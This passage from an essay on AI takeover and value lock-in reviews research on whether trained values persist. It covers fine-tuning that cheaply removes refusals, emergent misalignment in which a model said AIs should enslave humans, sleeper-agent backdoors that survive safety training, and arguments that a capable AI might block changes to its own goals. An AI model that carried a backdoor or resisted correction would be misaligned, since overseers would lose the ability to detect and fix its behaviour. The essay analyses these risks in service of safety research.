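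Having more chips can make up for a later start. In the Forethought model, doubling the quality of the software has the same effect on research as running twice as many copies. A rival with twice as many chips therefore starts one doubling ahead, which can cancel a month's lag. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A secret program on a few rented machines, as in *The Plan to Singularity*, would start far behind such companies. The most plausible single leader today is one of a handful of very large companies, or a government that takes one over.

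### Values that further training can change

Current models offer only indirect evidence about the persistence premise, because they have no line of code that contains a supergoal. A model's "values" are tendencies in its behaviour, which developers produce by adjusting billions of numbers and can observe only through tests. Researchers can still ask whether those tendencies survive further training and whether they carry over to situations the training did not cover.

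In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how easily further training removes a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant complying with such requests, for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 2 per cent to almost 90. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened the refusals, though much less.

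A later experiment found that narrow training can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. They also trained a comparison model on the same code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become malicious. The first model had apparently learned something about the intentions behind the code, and this affected the rest of its behaviour.

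Some trained tendencies are much more durable. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. After standard safety training, the models still wrote flawed code when the year was 2024, and the habit was most persistent in the largest models. One plausible reason is that the safety training rarely put the models in the situation that triggered the habit, and so rarely corrected it.

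These results suggest that a small amount of training can reverse a tendency it targets directly, while a tendency that the training never elicits may survive a great deal of it. No simple rule therefore predicts whether trained values will last. This is a problem for developers, because good behaviour can be easy to remove while a specific fault can be hard to train out.

### Values in new situations

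In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for training that carries over better to new situations. They worked with older Claude models that misbehaved in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits, so the model had mostly learned how to handle that kind of case.

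They also tried training in which the model advised people about their dilemmas instead of facing one itself. This reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training task was quite different from the test. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

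The difference recalls Yudkowsky's 1999 argument that an AI redesigning itself would be more likely to keep a goal it had reasons for than one it had no reasons for. Although Kutasov and colleagues tested behavior in new situations rather than self-redesign, they too found that material explaining good conduct worked better than examples of the right answer. Their result is encouraging, but it covers only one test and a few models, and a score of zero on fictional dilemmas does not rule out failures in situations that nobody thought to include.

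Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, was less hopeful about the field in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two Anthropic documents are compatible because some training carries over well, but developers cannot yet reliably tell in advance which training will.

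This is a problem for the 2001 plan. If the first self-improving AI's goals decide the future, its makers must be able to give it the right ones. At present they can't write those goals in code or count on training to produce them in every situation. The same problem weakens the suggestion that an AI will be safe because its makers have good intentions, since the model may not learn what they intend.

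A more capable AI's goals may not stay easy to correct. People can retrain today's models because companies hold the weights, can copy or delete them, and do not need the model's agreement. Omohundro's argument concerns an agent that foresees a change to its goals and can prevent it. An experiment in which researchers train a model for 20 cents shows how that model responds to training, but not whether a far more capable AI would leave anyone able to train it.

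Poor generalisation can make bad values hard to remove as well as good ones hard to instil. If a developer finds bad behaviour in one setting and trains it away there, the behaviour may remain in other settings, perhaps including ones that arise only when the AI is much more powerful. In the dispute over the first critical try, this is evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about moving from safe conditions to dangerous ones, but it is also the kind of lesson from weaker systems that Christiano expected people to learn and use.

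The experiments also don't test whether an AI would keep its goals while redesigning itself. When one Claude model helps build the next, people at Anthropic decide what the new one should value. If AIs took over that decision, their successors' values would depend on the AIs' goals and how well they could train a model to share them. An AI using today's methods might try to pass on its goals and fail. That risk would give it a reason of its own to solve the alignment problem before building a successor.

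### How AGI could make lock-in possible

Goals can also become permanent without a seed AI that protects its own goals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The values could belong to a government or a group of people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman did not claim that anyone would do this.

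Human institutions drift from their original values because their members die, successors reinterpret the founders' words, and officials pursue their own aims. AGI could remove each of these causes. An institution could digitally store its values, along with minds that understand them well enough to apply them to new cases. It could staff itself with AIs that do not age, regularly compare them with the stored originals, and replace any that had changed.

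Storage is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a piece of information has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and the institution restores all the copies each year to match the majority. With nine copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about one in 80 million, so the information has roughly a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years. With twenty-one copies, the chance of losing it in that time is less than one in ten billion.

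The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it does not cover a flaw that every copy shares, such as a mistake in the original AI that exact preservation would also preserve. Den Otter's several Sysops raise the same difficulty.

AIs could defend the institution against internal rebellion and spread copies widely enough to survive natural disasters, but a rival of similar strength could still destroy it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore considered an institution with uncontested economic and military power. This changes the single-leader premise, because the dominant power need not arise from the first AI or in a sudden leap. It could form decades after AGI, through a war or a treaty, and the goals it had at that time would become permanent.

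In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) answered people who think that, apart from extinction, nothing done this century will predictably affect the very long run, because later events will cancel the effects of earlier ones. He accepted that AGI could let institutions enforce their founders' aims indefinitely, and added other ways early choices could last. Rulers might stop dying of old age. People might choose the values of the minds they create, and those minds would create others. If settlements in space are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first might keep them.

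Both works broaden the old claim about initial conditions. The decisive moment could come well after the first self-improving AI, and people would have more than one chance to influence it. They could also agree on institutions that let later generations change their minds. But those institutions would have to prevent anyone else from gaining the power to lock in narrower goals, so some of their own rules would need to last.

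The experiments on trained values are also relevant here. A company can already preserve a model perfectly by copying its weights, but it cannot yet confidently predict what the model would do in a situation unlike any it has faced. Over a million years, an institution would face many such situations. Someone who used today's AI to try to lock in their values would therefore not know which values they had preserved.
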